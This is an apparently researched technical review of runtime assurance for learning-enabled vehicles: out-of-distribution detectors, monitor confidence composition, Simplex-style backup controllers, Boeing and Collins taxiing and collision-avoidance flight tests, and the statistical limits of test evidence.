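Heavy rain alters most of the picture, but a gap in the training data can be much less visible. In *Detection of Dataset Shifts in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder*, Cai, Ozdagli and Koutsoukos (2021) removed all training images in which the obstacle was between 15 and 45 metres away, then tested the car at distances from 0 to 50 metres. The network made large errors, and the detector missed 11 to 14 of the 50 runs.

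Giving more weight to the pixels that most influenced the distance estimate improved the results. Without these weights, an autoencoder that can't rebuild a speed-limit sign may give the image a high score, even though the sign has nothing to do with the distance. The weighted detector missed only 2 or 3 of the 50 runs with the gap. In the rain test, however, it gave false alarms in 3 or 4 of 50 ordinary runs, while the unweighted version gave none.

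A test outside driving gives the clearest example of a change that harms a network without looking very strange. In *Variational Autoencoder for Classification and Regression for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Cai, Ozdagli and Koutsoukos (2022) trained a network to identify gearbox faults from vibrations measured under a light load. The network was right 99.1% of the time under that load but only 60.5% under a heavy one.

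The detector often couldn't tell the loads apart. Its AUROC was between 0.57 and 0.70. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen unfamiliar input a higher strangeness score than a randomly chosen familiar one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

Results for airport images lie in between. Boeing supplied pictures of aircraft, ground vehicles and people, and Vanderbilt trained its detector without the pictures of people. In a set of slides, *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Koutsoukos reports an AUROC of about 0.85 for recognising people as unfamiliar. The detector would therefore score a picture of an aircraft or ground vehicle as less familiar than a picture of a person in about 15% of comparisons.

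Vanderbilt also applied the method to a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline. Losing the pipeline is one of the situations that Koutsoukos lists, and a Vanderbilt slide labels such moments "Pipe Visibility Lost". The slides show that the team connected the detector to this vehicle, but they include no false-alarm rate or delay to compare with the braking tests.

### Combining the confidence of several monitors

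The University of Pennsylvania's monitors check whether the assumptions behind a safety proof still hold. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021), Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues built one monitor for each assumption. Each monitor estimates the probability that its assumption is true, and a formula combines the estimates into a single measure of confidence in the proof.

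They tested this on a simulated underwater vehicle steered by a neural network. To be safe, the vehicle had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline for the next 30 seconds, to keep the pipeline within sonar range. The proof had two assumptions: the vehicle's position and heading are within the region the proof covers, and the vehicle moves as the model predicts.

The vehicle's exact position is uncertain, so the first monitor keeps many guesses, called particles, and updates their weights with each new measurement. If particles with 90% of the total weight lie in the covered region, the monitor reports 0.9. The second monitor checks whether any version of the model within the assumed limits could have produced the last four observations.

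The proof depends on both assumptions, so the simplest formula multiplies their probabilities. If the monitors report 0.9 and 0.8, the combined confidence is 0.72. This is correct if the assumptions are independent, but often they aren't. For example, a vehicle with a stuck fin turns too slowly and may soon leave the covered region as well.

In 194 runs, the vehicle approached the pipeline and had to turn sharply, with a 33% chance that one of its fins would stick. When either assumption was false, the vehicle stayed safe only 6% of the time, so the assumptions mattered for safety. The table shows how well the monitors predicted whether the vehicle would stay safe, using the same measure as for the gearbox. The table also includes a standard test problem in which a car with a weak engine has to build up speed to climb a hill.

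| Monitor | Underwater vehicle | Car on a hill |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state (car) or current state (vehicle) | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Agreement with the model | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Product of the two | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Combination learned from joint data | 0.92 | 0.76 |

Multiplying the probabilities helped only slightly for the underwater vehicle and more for the car. The learned combination was much better for the underwater vehicle, but it requires data from runs in which both monitors operated together. Engineers can calculate the product without such data, which is useful when different teams develop the monitors.

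A monitor that supports safety decisions also needs to be calibrated, so that when it reports 80% confidence, the vehicle stays safe in about 80% of cases. For the underwater vehicle, the product was wrong by 11 percentage points on average and overstated safety by up to 18. Ruchkin and colleagues consider overconfidence the worse error because it leads to missed alarms. They tried squaring the product, which lowers 0.72 to 0.52. This removed the overconfidence for the underwater vehicle but raised the average error to 24 points, mostly by making the monitor too cautious. Squaring did not solve the problem for the car. They suggest using such monitors for early warning rather than for the final judgment about safety. Vanderbilt later used detector outputs similarly, as one input to a running estimate of risk.

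### Familiar mistakes and harmless surprises

The main objection to detecting unfamiliar images is that an unfamiliar image isn't necessarily dangerous. In 36 of the 105 runs with painted lines, the detectors raised an alarm but the car didn't crash. A vehicle that stopped at every alarm would have stopped unnecessarily in those runs.

Mistakes on familiar images are a more serious problem. Berkeley's retrained TaxiNet still failed in 17 to 18% of runs, although its training and test scenes came from the same Scenic program. Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would not raise an alarm in most of those failures.

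The statistical guarantee limits only the rate of false alarms, not the rate of missed dangers. If an engineer replaced the strangeness score with a random number, about 1% of familiar images would still have a p-value below 0.01, as guaranteed, but so would just 1% of the dangerous ones. Only experiments can show how many dangers a particular score misses.

Even the limit on false alarms requires assumptions that a moving vehicle doesn't meet, because successive video frames aren't independent. Cai and Koutsoukos wrote in 2020 that the p-values from the autoencoder's rebuilt images were independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1. In 2022, they wrote that the p-values are not, because all the rebuilt images come from the same input. For the one-class network, they chose a window long enough to make the correlation between scores weak, but acknowledged that this gives no guarantee either.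 The low false-alarm rates of both detectors are therefore experimental results.

The best reply to the objection is that an alarm is useful even when the network is right. Engineers measure a network's error rate on images similar to its training data. In a downpour that those images don't include, the measured rate may no longer apply, so the vehicle should drive cautiously until someone has tested it in such rain. This justifies having a detector, but not treating the absence of an alarm as evidence of safety. Cai and Koutsoukos write that unfamiliar inputs need not cause large errors, and they leave open how to identify the ones that do.

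### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

Newer detectors can perform very well on narrow tasks. *Digital Twin-based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Autonomous Vessels* (2025) predicts a ship's next states and estimates whether they will be unfamiliar, so that the crew can intervene before the ship reaches them. In simulations of five vessels with sensor noise and ocean currents, the AUROC reached 0.99. This score can't fairly be compared with the 0.85 for Boeing's airport images, because a ship's motion takes far fewer numbers to describe than a photograph does. Research on cameras also continues, for example in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which is about landing an aircraft by vision.

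The review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats these detectors as only one part of monitoring. It recommends looking for gradual changes across many inputs as well as for single strange ones. It also recommends monitoring the sensors, the surroundings, the data flow, and the network's response time and outputs. Some of these checks could catch errors on familiar images. For example, if a braking network's distance estimate jumps from 20 metres to 60 between two frames, a monitor can reject it even when the image looks ordinary.

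## Backup controllers tested with deliberately defective networks

When a monitor rejects a braking network's distance estimate, the car needs another way to stay safe. Collins and Vanderbilt both built systems that hand control to a simpler backup controller when a monitor detects danger. Collins also tested its system with networks it had deliberately trained badly.

### From Simplex to ASTM F3269

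Barron Associates' *Runtime Assurance for Complex Autonomy* traces the idea of a backup controller to the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha, Bruce Krogh and Danbing Seto developed at Carnegie Mellon from the 1990s. A Simplex system pairs a high-performing controller that nobody can fully verify with a less capable one that is simple enough to verify. Decision logic lets the high-performing controller act while the vehicle is safe and otherwise switches to the simpler one. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022) compare this to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

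The logic has to switch to the backup before anything goes wrong. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall, travelling at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no backup can prevent the crash. So the logic has to check whether the backup could still keep the vehicle safe if it took over now. HRL's proved check on commands for the Army vehicle works the same way, with braking as the backup.

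The complex controller can also be a person. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a tight turn, and the aircraft dived from more than 17,000 feet. Onboard software constantly compared the path of a possible recovery with a map of the terrain. When it detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, it rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. A backup like this doesn't need a model of the controller it overrides, whether that controller is a pilot or a neural network.

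ASTM International, a standards organisation, turned the idea into a standard for unmanned aircraft, F3269, in 2017. The title of the second edition, published in 2021, refers to aircraft in general. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain how the standard works in their paper *ASTM F3269*. The untrusted part is called the complex function, and the backup is called the recovery function. A safety monitor decides which should be in control, and a switch carries out the decision. An input manager checks data from untrusted sources before the monitor and the backup can use it.

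The monitor, switch and backup must meet the same assurance level that the complex function would have needed. If a steering network's task is at level A, the strictest, all three must be at level A too. Developers must also show that, wherever the network operates, a monitor can detect its misbehaviour and a backup can keep the aircraft safe. If they find a gap in this coverage, they must close it or prohibit the network from operating there. For example, if the only monitor relies on seeing painted lines, the network must not steer on an unmarked taxiway.

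In return, developers don't have to assure the network itself. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, accepts that a network may still behave unexpectedly, as long as the architecture keeps this from affecting safety. One aim of the standard is to let developers update the network after certification with few changes to the approval. This would be useful for a system like TaxiNet, which Berkeley had to re-evaluate in full after each retraining.

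### Four places for a monitor

Cofer distinguishes monitors by what they observe.

| Monitor observes | What it looks for | Example for taxiing |
|---|---|---|
| The network's input | Conditions in which the network is known to do badly | An image of a runway intersection |
| Activity inside the network | Patterns associated with poor performance or low confidence | Units that were rarely active together in training |
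| The network's output | Values that break a limit or contradict each other | A position that jumps 5 metres between two images |
| The vehicle | A violation of the safety requirement itself | An aircraft close to the runway's edge |

A monitor that checks the network's input or internal activity can give an early warning, but only if engineers know which images or patterns go with errors. Detectors of unfamiliar images have the same limitation. A monitor that tracks the vehicle's position doesn't need this knowledge. It can detect that an aircraft is drifting towards the edge whether the cause is a strange image, a familiar one or a bug in the steering software. But it needs a position measurement that doesn't come from the network it is checking.

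### Keeping a taxiing aircraft on the runway

The Collins design protects a Boeing taxiing network similar to TaxiNet. Three monitors estimate the cross-track error without using the network.

The system prefers the GPS monitor, which starts from a known position and adds up the aircraft's sideways velocity. A second monitor finds the painted centreline using classical computer vision, meaning hand-written algorithms that detect edges and patterns. The system uses this second estimate when GPS is unavailable or has the larger error, and also to reset the GPS position. When both are unavailable, an inertial monitor takes over, starting from their best recent estimate and adding up measurements of acceleration.

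The inertial monitor comes last because its position error can grow faster than that of GPS. It adds up its acceleration measurements twice, first to get velocity and then position, so a constant acceleration error a becomes a position error of at²/2. In an invented example, an acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared makes the position wrong by 0.5 metres after 10 seconds and 18 metres after a minute. If GPS instead measures sideways velocity with an error of 0.05 metres per second, the position is also wrong by 0.5 metres after 10 seconds, but by only 3 metres after a minute.

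Each estimate therefore comes with an estimate of its error, and a monitor selector continually picks the estimate with the highest confidence. A contingency manager then gives one of three commands. NORMAL lets the network keep guiding the aircraft, SLOW reduces the aircraft's speed, and HALT stops it. The manager bases the command on where the aircraft is and where it would come to rest if it braked now.

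Suppose, in another invented example, that the aircraft is 3 metres from the edge of the runway and would drift another 2 metres towards it while stopping. If the position estimate may be wrong by e metres, the remaining room in the worst case is

3 - 2 - e.

If e is 0.8, 0.2 metres are left and the aircraft may continue. If e is 1.2, the result is -0.2 metres and the manager has to intervene, although the aircraft is in the same position and only the quality of the information differs.

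In the second case, the aircraft might end up 0.2 metres off the runway even if it braked at once. A real system therefore needs extra margin to cover the time between checks. It must also allow for a sudden increase in e, for example when GPS fails and a less accurate monitor takes over.

SLOW is useful in this example because halving the speed cuts the braking distance to about a quarter. If the aircraft's heading stays the same, the drift while stopping falls from 2 metres to 0.5, so an aircraft 3 metres from the edge has 1.3 metres to spare even when e is 1.2. Cofer adds that slowing down allows time for the network's estimate to improve and the monitors' confidence to rise.

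Collins also included a detector of unfamiliar images, but in the unusual role of helping to decide whether to return control to the network after a SLOW or HALT. A missed detection matters less in this role because the other monitors still track the aircraft's position.

Collins described the whole design in AADL, a language for modelling system architectures, and checked it with a tool called AGREE. Each component has a contract stating what it guarantees and what it assumes about its inputs. In simplified form, each monitor might guarantee that the true position lies within its stated error. The selector would guarantee to pass on the estimate with the smallest error, and the manager to halt the aircraft whenever the worst-case room runs out. If the brakes also work as assumed, the aircraft stays on the runway. AGREE checks that the components' guarantees together imply the guarantee for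 the whole system, and none of the contracts requires the network to be right.

Programmers can still make mistakes when they turn a contract into code. Collins and its partner Kestrel Institute therefore synthesised both the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, together with a proof that the code is correct. Like the proofs about the Army vehicle, this one doesn't cover errors in the sensors' measurements.

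### Networks trained for the wrong time of day

To test the design, Collins needed a network that would fail reliably. It trained one network only on morning images and another only on afternoon images, then ran each at a different time of day from its training images. Berkeley's study suggests one reason this might cause failures. The aircraft's shadow enters the picture in the afternoon, so it may not appear in any of the morning training images.

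| Training images | Time of test | Monitors | What Cofer shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning only | 16:00 | Off | The effect of the defective network |
| Morning only | 16:00 | On | The monitors intervene and keep the aircraft safe |
| Afternoon only | 12:00 | On | SLOW or HALT, depending on the predicted cross-track error |

The first two tests are the most informative because they differ only in the monitors. For the afternoon network, Cofer shows no run without monitors, so it is unclear whether the aircraft would have left the runway. Cofer also gives no figures for the number of runs, the distance from the edge or how often the aircraft stopped unnecessarily. A run with a well-trained network would have helped show whether it made unnecessary stops, since a system that always stopped the aircraft would also pass all the tests with monitors.

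The tests show that the parts work together when the network is wrong and the other sensors are right. They included no faults in GPS or the inertial system, and none that would affect the network and the line detector at the same time. A dirty lens could affect both if they use the same camera, and so could the runway intersection where the centreline disappears. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, by He, Schumann and Yu, later examined monitors for a similar centreline network and included a partly blocked lens among the faults. Boeing's trials on aircraft also used the Collins approach.

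### Predicting the next second on a model car

Collins could rely on a mapped runway and a simple rule for stopping. Vanderbilt tried a more general method on the F1/10, the one-tenth-scale racing car that Pennsylvania had used for Verisig. Twenty times a second, the software takes the steering and speed command from the active controller and calculates everywhere the car could be in the next second if that command stayed the same. If this reachable set touches a wall, an obstacle or the predicted path of another car, a backup controller takes over.

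Musau and colleagues chose one second because the car can stop within that time at speeds below 1.5 metres per second. The calculation may take no more than 25 milliseconds. The software covers the car's possible positions with boxes, starting with time steps of a tenth of a second. While time remains, it halves the steps and repeats the calculation, which makes the boxes fit more tightly and can remove a false alarm. Once the backup is in control, the original controller must propose safe commands for 1.5 seconds before it can take over again, which keeps control from switching back and forth.

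The team tested three controllers in simulation. A pure pursuit controller followed the middle of the track, and a gap follower steered towards the widest opening. The third was a neural network trained on camera images to imitate pure pursuit. The team tested 12 combinations of speed, obstacles and number of opponents, with five one-minute runs of each. The table shows the total number of runs in which the car hit something.

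| Controller | Collisions without backup | Collisions with backup |
|---|---|---|
| Pure pursuit | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Gap follower | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |
| Camera network | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |

The backup prevented all of the collisions with pure pursuit and most of those with the camera network, even though nobody had analysed the network. The gap follower had more collisions with the backup than without it, but Musau and colleagues write that collisions "meaningfully decreased" for both the gap follower and the network. All ten of the gap follower's collisions with the backup happened at the lowest speed with the smaller number of opponents, where it had never crashed on its own.

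The backup was a gap follower limited to 0.3 metres per second. The opponents drove at 0.5, so the difference in speed may have contributed to the crashes. Musau and colleagues assumed that the backup was safe but had not verified it. They acknowledge that the guarantees apply to the reachable set but not to the whole architecture, since the car can still get into a position from which every path ends in a collision. In later experiments, looking further ahead eliminated the collisions but put the backup in control much more often.

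Uncertainty has a similar effect. When the software had the car's exact position and used one fixed set of values for the motor and other parts of the model, the camera network was in control 80% of the time. Allowing the values to vary by 25% reduced this to 56%. When the car also had to estimate its position, a variation of 45% left the network in control less than 2% of the time, because the reachable set had become so large that it nearly always touched something.

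The method was also fast enough to run on the real car's small computer, where the calculation took about 10 milliseconds on average and rarely missed its deadline. The collision figures all come from simulation.

### What the backup depends on

Both designs require trust in the monitors' sensors instead of the network. Vanderbilt's software assumes that the position and speed of the other cars are known. Collins addresses the risk of sensor failure by using GPS, a line detector and inertial measurements, which fail for different reasons, so one will probably still work when another doesn't.

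Hobbs and colleagues advise against runtime assurance when a simple controller could do the job, so if GPS is accurate enough to check the network, there should be a reason not to steer by GPS instead. One reason is that following a runway's centreline requires more accuracy than staying on the runway. An estimate that is wrong by 2 metres may be good enough to keep an aircraft on a wide runway, but not to meet Boeing's limit of 1.5 metres from the centreline. The trusted sensors may also be unavailable for a while.

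A trusted second source is much harder to find for the braking network. GPS can't locate a pedestrian, and lidar detects only that something is in the way. If the car had another sensor that recognised every pedestrian, it would hardly need the network. The approach therefore suits hazards engineers can put on a map, like the edge of a runway, better than hazards the vehicle has to recognise.

Cofer also questions an assumption of his own design, that engineers can define monitors and a backup that are easier to verify than the network. For taxiing they probably can, because the backup only has to slow down and stop. An aircraft in flight can't stop, so for collision avoidance in the program's second phase, Collins planned a separate "baseline avoidance function" as the backup. This function has to find a safe way round the other aircraft and is itself a substantial piece of software.

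Hobbs and colleagues describe two ways to deal with this. One is to verify the backup, the monitor and the switching logic thoroughly before operation. The other leaves the backup unverified but has the vehicle calculate, before each step, a path the backup could follow to a state known to be safe, such as standing still in a clear spot. If the vehicle can't find a new path, it follows the last one it found. The second method doesn't require a general proof about the backup, but the prediction still has to be right about the vehicle's motion and the obstacles.

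Needless interventions are also a problem, since a stopped aircraft blocks the runway for others. Collins addresses this with a SLOW command, which the system can use instead of stopping the aircraft when it is uncertain. The developers of the F-16 system went further and ranked their requirements, with "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. One pilot had told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and triggered the recovery when they felt they had to. The developers concluded that the system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained before it was too late to recover. Collins published no comparable limit for taxiing.

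### From landing aircraft to foundation models

*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes an attempt to get a trustworthy check from the camera itself, using a method borrowed from GPS. A GPS receiver that picks up more satellites than it needs can check whether their signals agree. In the landing system, a neural network locates features of the runway in the image and estimates the uncertainty of each. If there are more features than the software needs to work out the aircraft's position, one misplaced feature will disagree with the rest. The check can miss consistent errors. If the network mistook a taxiway for the runway, for example, all the features might agree and still lead the aircraft to the wrong place.

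*SAFE-TAXI* (Pant, Lin and colleagues, 2025) extends runtime assurance to several unmanned aircraft taxiing at once. Stopping is a more complicated backup with several aircraft, because one that stops may block the next.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same kind of guard around foundation models, the large general-purpose models that interpret images and text. The paper describes such models as too large and open-ended to verify directly. It would use them as assistants that describe a scene or suggest a plan but don't control the vehicle. Other software would check their results wherever engineers can specify what is correct. While the vehicle is moving, a Simplex system would monitor the learned controller and switch to a verified safe controller when the learned one breaks a safety limit.

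This is a research agenda that hasn't yet been tested in vehicle trials, and it would still depend on sensing. Zheng and colleagues want the model's interface to report "unknown" when the evidence is missing or too uncertain, but that wouldn't help if the model gave a wrong answer with high confidence.

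## Trials on aircraft: taxiing and collision avoidance

Boeing tested some of the program's methods on real aircraft, without the control that a simulator gives engineers over sensor readings and the aircraft's response. In the first phase, a small test aircraft had to taxi around an obstacle and operate with a degraded camera image. In 2021, two aircraft flew conflicting courses while a neural network planned how one of them should avoid the other.

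### The taxi trial

Berkeley, Collins and SGT installed their software on a Boeing ground rig connected to the X-Plane flight simulator, and on the aircraft itself. DARPA described two tests from the live exercise. In one, the software detected an obstacle during taxiing and the aircraft steered around it. In the other, it detected noise or an obstruction in the camera feed and stopped the aircraft until it could safely continue.

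The trial is good evidence that the parts worked together, because the software detected a problem on a moving aircraft, selected a response and made the aircraft carry it out. But DARPA did not report the number of runs, the taxiing speed, the distance from the obstacle or the number of unnecessary stops. It also did not report the time of day or the position on the runway, which had made a large difference to TaxiNet's failures in simulation.

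DARPA called the technologies "capable of provably enhancing system safety". Some of the software came with proofs, including Berkeley's method for choosing a safe response, but none of those proofs shows that the aircraft will notice every obstacle or bad image.

### Moving with eyes closed

Laine, Chiu and Tomlin (2020), in *Eyes-Closed Safety Kernels*, point out that plans for avoiding a moving obstacle usually assume that the vehicle will go on seeing it. If the camera fails halfway through the manoeuvre, the plan may no longer be safe. Berkeley's method, the eyes-closed safety kernel, keeps the vehicle in situations where it could still avoid the obstacle without ever seeing it again.

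Suppose a baggage cart stands 10 metres to one side of an aircraft's path and can drive at up to 3 metres per second. If the camera fails, the cart may be up to 3t metres from its last known position after t seconds. An aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second that will pass the cart in 2 seconds can carry on, because the cart can have moved only 6 metres by then and can't catch up afterwards. If the aircraft is still 4 seconds away, the cart could move 12 metres and be in its path. This example ignores the size of both vehicles.

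The aircraft could brake instead. Braking at 2 metres per second squared, it would stop 17 metres from the cart's last known position. In the worst case, which the calculation assumes, the cart would drive straight at the stopped aircraft and could reach it in 5.7 seconds. Stopping is therefore safe for the next five seconds but not for the next ten. To guarantee safety for longer, the aircraft would have to turn and move away.

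Laine and colleagues write this as a game between the vehicle and the obstacle. In simplified notation, its value is

V = max over the vehicle's plans of [ min over the obstacle's movements and all times up to T of d ],

where d is negative if the two are in collision. The vehicle has to choose its whole plan first, because it will receive no new information, while the obstacle can respond to that plan. The kernel is the set of all situations in which V is zero or more.

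A computer solves the game before the vehicle moves. It calculates everywhere the obstacle could be at each moment, then works backwards to find every starting state from which the vehicle can stay clear of that growing region. The onboard software only has to look up the answer, which takes milliseconds. Any controller, including a neural network, may drive as long as the vehicle stays inside this set of states, the kernel. The stored manoeuvre takes over if V falls close to zero or the vehicle loses sight of the obstacle. This method requires the vehicle to leave more room than it would need if it could rely on its camera.

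Laine and colleagues demonstrated the method with calculations for two simulated cars over a five-second horizon. The controlled car was faster than the other, so it could escape from nearly every starting position. The exceptions were positions where the cars already overlapped, or where the controlled car was heading for the other and couldn't turn away in time.

The advance calculation covers a grid of possible states, which limits how detailed the model can be. With 100 values for each variable, three variables give a million grid points and six give a trillion. The two cars have six variables between them, but Laine and colleagues needed only three, because only the position of one car relative to the other matters.

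The guarantee also requires the vehicle to detect immediately that it has lost sight of the obstacle. DARPA credited the kernel with detecting anomalous inputs, but Laine and colleagues explicitly leave detection to other software. Vanderbilt's rain detectors took up to about a second, during which the cart could move another 3 metres, so engineers would have to allow for the delay. If the detector misses the failure, the stored manoeuvre starts only if V falls close to zero.

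### Boeing's learned planner

In its second phase, the program moved from the runway into the air. The aircraft had to "remain well clear", which means keeping a set distance from other traffic rather than just avoiding a collision. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023) describes a planner that Boeing trained to do this with reinforcement learning. The planner steers the aircraft around one other aircraft (the intruder) at the same altitude and then back to its original route.

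The network has two hidden layers of 256 units. Its eight inputs are the speed and heading of each aircraft, and the distance and direction to the intruder and to the goal. It learned in a simplified two-dimensional simulation of 20 by 20 kilometres, where both aircraft started on a circle and headed for its centre so that their paths would conflict. Training took 10^8 steps, equivalent to about three years of flying.

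Boeing made the simplified aircraft less agile than the real one, a Cessna 208 Caravan, so that the Caravan could follow any plan the network produced. For example, the simplified aircraft could turn at only 3 degrees per second, while the Caravan can turn at 5. At 70 metres per second, the simplified aircraft's turning radius was about 1,340 metres, compared with about 800 for the Caravan.

This makes the training cautious about the Caravan but not about the intruder. The network was trained with perfect information about an intruder that never reacted or changed course. If a real intruder flying at 60 metres per second turned by 10 degrees, it would be about a kilometre from its predicted position after 100 seconds.

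The network plans a route, and the aircraft's ordinary controller follows it and corrects for small errors. When Boeing connected the network directly to the vehicle controller, differences between the simplified and the real dynamics caused oscillations. Boeing therefore ran the network forward in the simplified world to produce a route of 20 waypoints, 20 seconds apart. The last waypoint comes from the original route, and each of the other 19 takes 20 decisions by the network. The calculation takes less than 60 milliseconds. Other software can check the complete route before the aircraft flies any of it.

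Boeing tested the planner in more than 10,000 random simulated encounters. In 98% of them, the aircraft avoided the conflict and returned to its route. In the other 2%, it couldn't return to its route while keeping a safe distance. Osipychev and colleagues conclude that the planner fails too often to work alone and "requires a safety layer constructed on top".

They attribute most of the failures to encounters that began with the intruder too close to avoid. A safety layer couldn't have prevented those failures either, although an earlier warning might have. But Boeing's collision-avoidance networks also had weaknesses, such as the missing turn that Collins found with Marabou.

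### Two aircraft near Moses Lake

Boeing demonstrated the planner in 2021 at Grant County International Airport, near Moses Lake, Washington. The Caravan carried the planner, and a second aircraft acted as the intruder. Cofer and colleagues described the flights at an avionics conference the following year, in the paper *Flight Test of a Collision Avoidance Neural Network with Run-Time Assurance*.

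The Caravan received the intruder's position by ADS-B, a system in which an aircraft works out its position by satellite navigation and broadcasts it by radio. The flights therefore tested planning and switching but not perception. An aircraft without a working transmitter would not have appeared in the planner's inputs.

Cofer describes how the Collins safety layer worked. When an alert came in, the neural network and a conventional backup planner each proposed a route. The monitor predicted the intruder's path and the Caravan's path under each proposal, and checked whether the Caravan would stay well clear. A selector then chose one of the two. Unlike the taxiing monitors, this one evaluated whole routes in advance.

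Such an assessment depends on how well it predicts the intruder's movements. In its plans for the second phase, Collins said the goal was to keep the required separation "given assumptions about traffic behavior". In one flight test, the planner produced a new route to extend the period the monitor could assess. Replanning also helps when an intruder changes course, because the software can start again from the intruder's latest position.

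The table lists the four kinds of test that Cofer describes, with the question each could help to answer.

| Test | What it could help to establish |
|---|---|
| Encounters from various directions | Whether the aircraft accepts and flies a sound route |
| Moving weather cell | Whether the system can avoid more than one moving hazard |
| Deliberately defective network | Whether the selector rejects a bad route and uses the backup |
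| Replanning | Whether the aircraft can change to a new route during an encounter |

The network that Osipychev and colleagues describe has inputs for only one intruder. If the flights used that version, the network could not have taken both an aircraft and the weather cell into account. The monitor would then have had to reject any route that avoided the aircraft but led into the weather cell.

The test with the defective network is the most direct check on the safety layer, but its value depends on the defect. The safety layer can easily reject a route that leads straight at the intruder, but a small error in the predicted path can make a route that passes slightly too close look acceptable.

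Cofer's slides don't give the number of encounters in any of these tests or how close the aircraft came to each other. They also don't show how often the selector chose the backup, or how many of those switches were unnecessary or late. Late switches matter in a head-on encounter because two aircraft each flying at 70 metres per second get 700 metres closer during a 5-second delay.

Cofer writes in *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns* that the flights used run-time assurance "to guarantee the absence of unintended behaviors" in the collision-avoidance system. Such a guarantee would need an argument that the monitor catches every dangerous route and that the backup always has a safe one, since a handful of flights can't show this. It would also hold only while the radio reports and the predictions were accurate.

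### How much a few encounters can show

Flights are good at exposing faults that affect every encounter. The software flown near Moses Lake had to convert radio reports and satellite positions into the planner's coordinates, produce a route in time, and convert that route into latitudes and longitudes for the aircraft to follow. If someone had mixed up two coordinate systems, the first flight would probably have revealed it. A simulator may miss this kind of mistake if it supplies the data in a different form.

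Rare faults are a different matter. If a system fails in a fraction p of encounters, the probability of no failures in n independent encounters is (1 - p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the value for which a perfect record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 - p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 - p) ≈ -3. For small p, ln(1 - p) is close to -p, so p is about 3/n. This is the same limit as for the simulator runs, and statisticians call it the rule of three. The table compares it with the exact limit.

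| Encounters, all successful | Exact 95% limit on failure rate | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 33 | 8.7% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Ten encounters without a failure are weak evidence that Boeing's planner is safe. If the planner failed in 2% of encounters in the air, as it did in simulation, it would still have an 82% chance of completing ten without a failure, even with no safety layer. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate with the safety layer was below 2%, Boeing would have needed 149 successful encounters in a row. Showing that the rate was below one in a million would take 57 years of continuous flying at ten minutes per encounter, compared with nearly three years for the same limit in TaxiNet's simulator.

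The same limit applies to the selector. Even if it correctly rejected the defective network's route in all five encounters, it could still miss up to 45% of such routes.

Even these figures are optimistic, because staged encounters are not independent samples of ordinary traffic. Engineers choose the geometries, brief both crews and use the same two aircraft each time. A hundred successful encounters with an intruder that flies straight are very weak evidence that the system would avoid one that turns. There were far more simulated encounters, but they had the same limitation because Boeing's simulated intruder never reacted either.

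The same calculation applies to larger flight programs. *Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Flight Test Results with ACAS Xr* (Rorie and Smith, 2024) describes NASA flights, completed in October 2023, in which a modified S-76B helicopter flew encounters with another crewed helicopter. NASA flew 33 scripted test runs with ACAS Xr, the collision-avoidance system under test. Thirty-three independent successes would leave an upper limit of about 9% on the failure rate.

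Engineers still use flights mainly to learn how their systems behave outside the simulator. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes run-time assurance on an F-16 test jet, where the software supervised a human pilot instead of a neural network. Boeing kept using the Caravan to demonstrate autonomous flight, although Chidambaram (2024), in *Airspace Autonomy*, still called verifying machine learning "a significant challenge".

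Reliable Robotics flew another Caravan, an autonomous one, in deliberate encounters around Hollister airport in California under a contract with the Federal Aviation Administration. According to AIN's *Reliable Completes Detect and Avoid Tests Near Airports* (2026), the flights confirmed that the collision-avoidance system ACAS X behaves differently near an airport than en route.

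## The Vanderbilt toolchain and the underwater vehicle trials

The results of Boeing's flights apply only to the versions of the network, monitor and backup planner that were on board. Vanderbilt built a set of tools to track such versions and to collect safety evidence from the start of a design. According to Vanderbilt University's *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems (ALC)*, the project had $7.4 million in funding and ran from April 2018 to April 2022. Gabor Karsai led it, with Xenofon Koutsoukos, Taylor Johnson, Janos Sztipanovits and Abhishek Dubey.

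The project's main example was an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline along the seafloor. Vanderbilt worked on simulated vehicles, including the commercial BlueROV2, and on a vehicle belonging to Northrop Grumman. Nearly all the published figures come from simulation.

### From a block diagram to a trained network

Hartsell, Mahadevan and colleagues (2019) took one network through the ALC toolchain in *CPS Design with Learning-Enabled Components*. The network received images from a forward-looking camera and had to choose a heading that kept the simulated vehicle on course along the pipe.

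Engineers first draw the vehicle as a block diagram showing the inputs and outputs of each hardware and software component. This model had 21 types of component and 27 types of message. In the controller, a path planner chooses the heading and a conventional feedback controller turns the vehicle towards it. Two more blocks convert their output into commands for the propeller and the fins.

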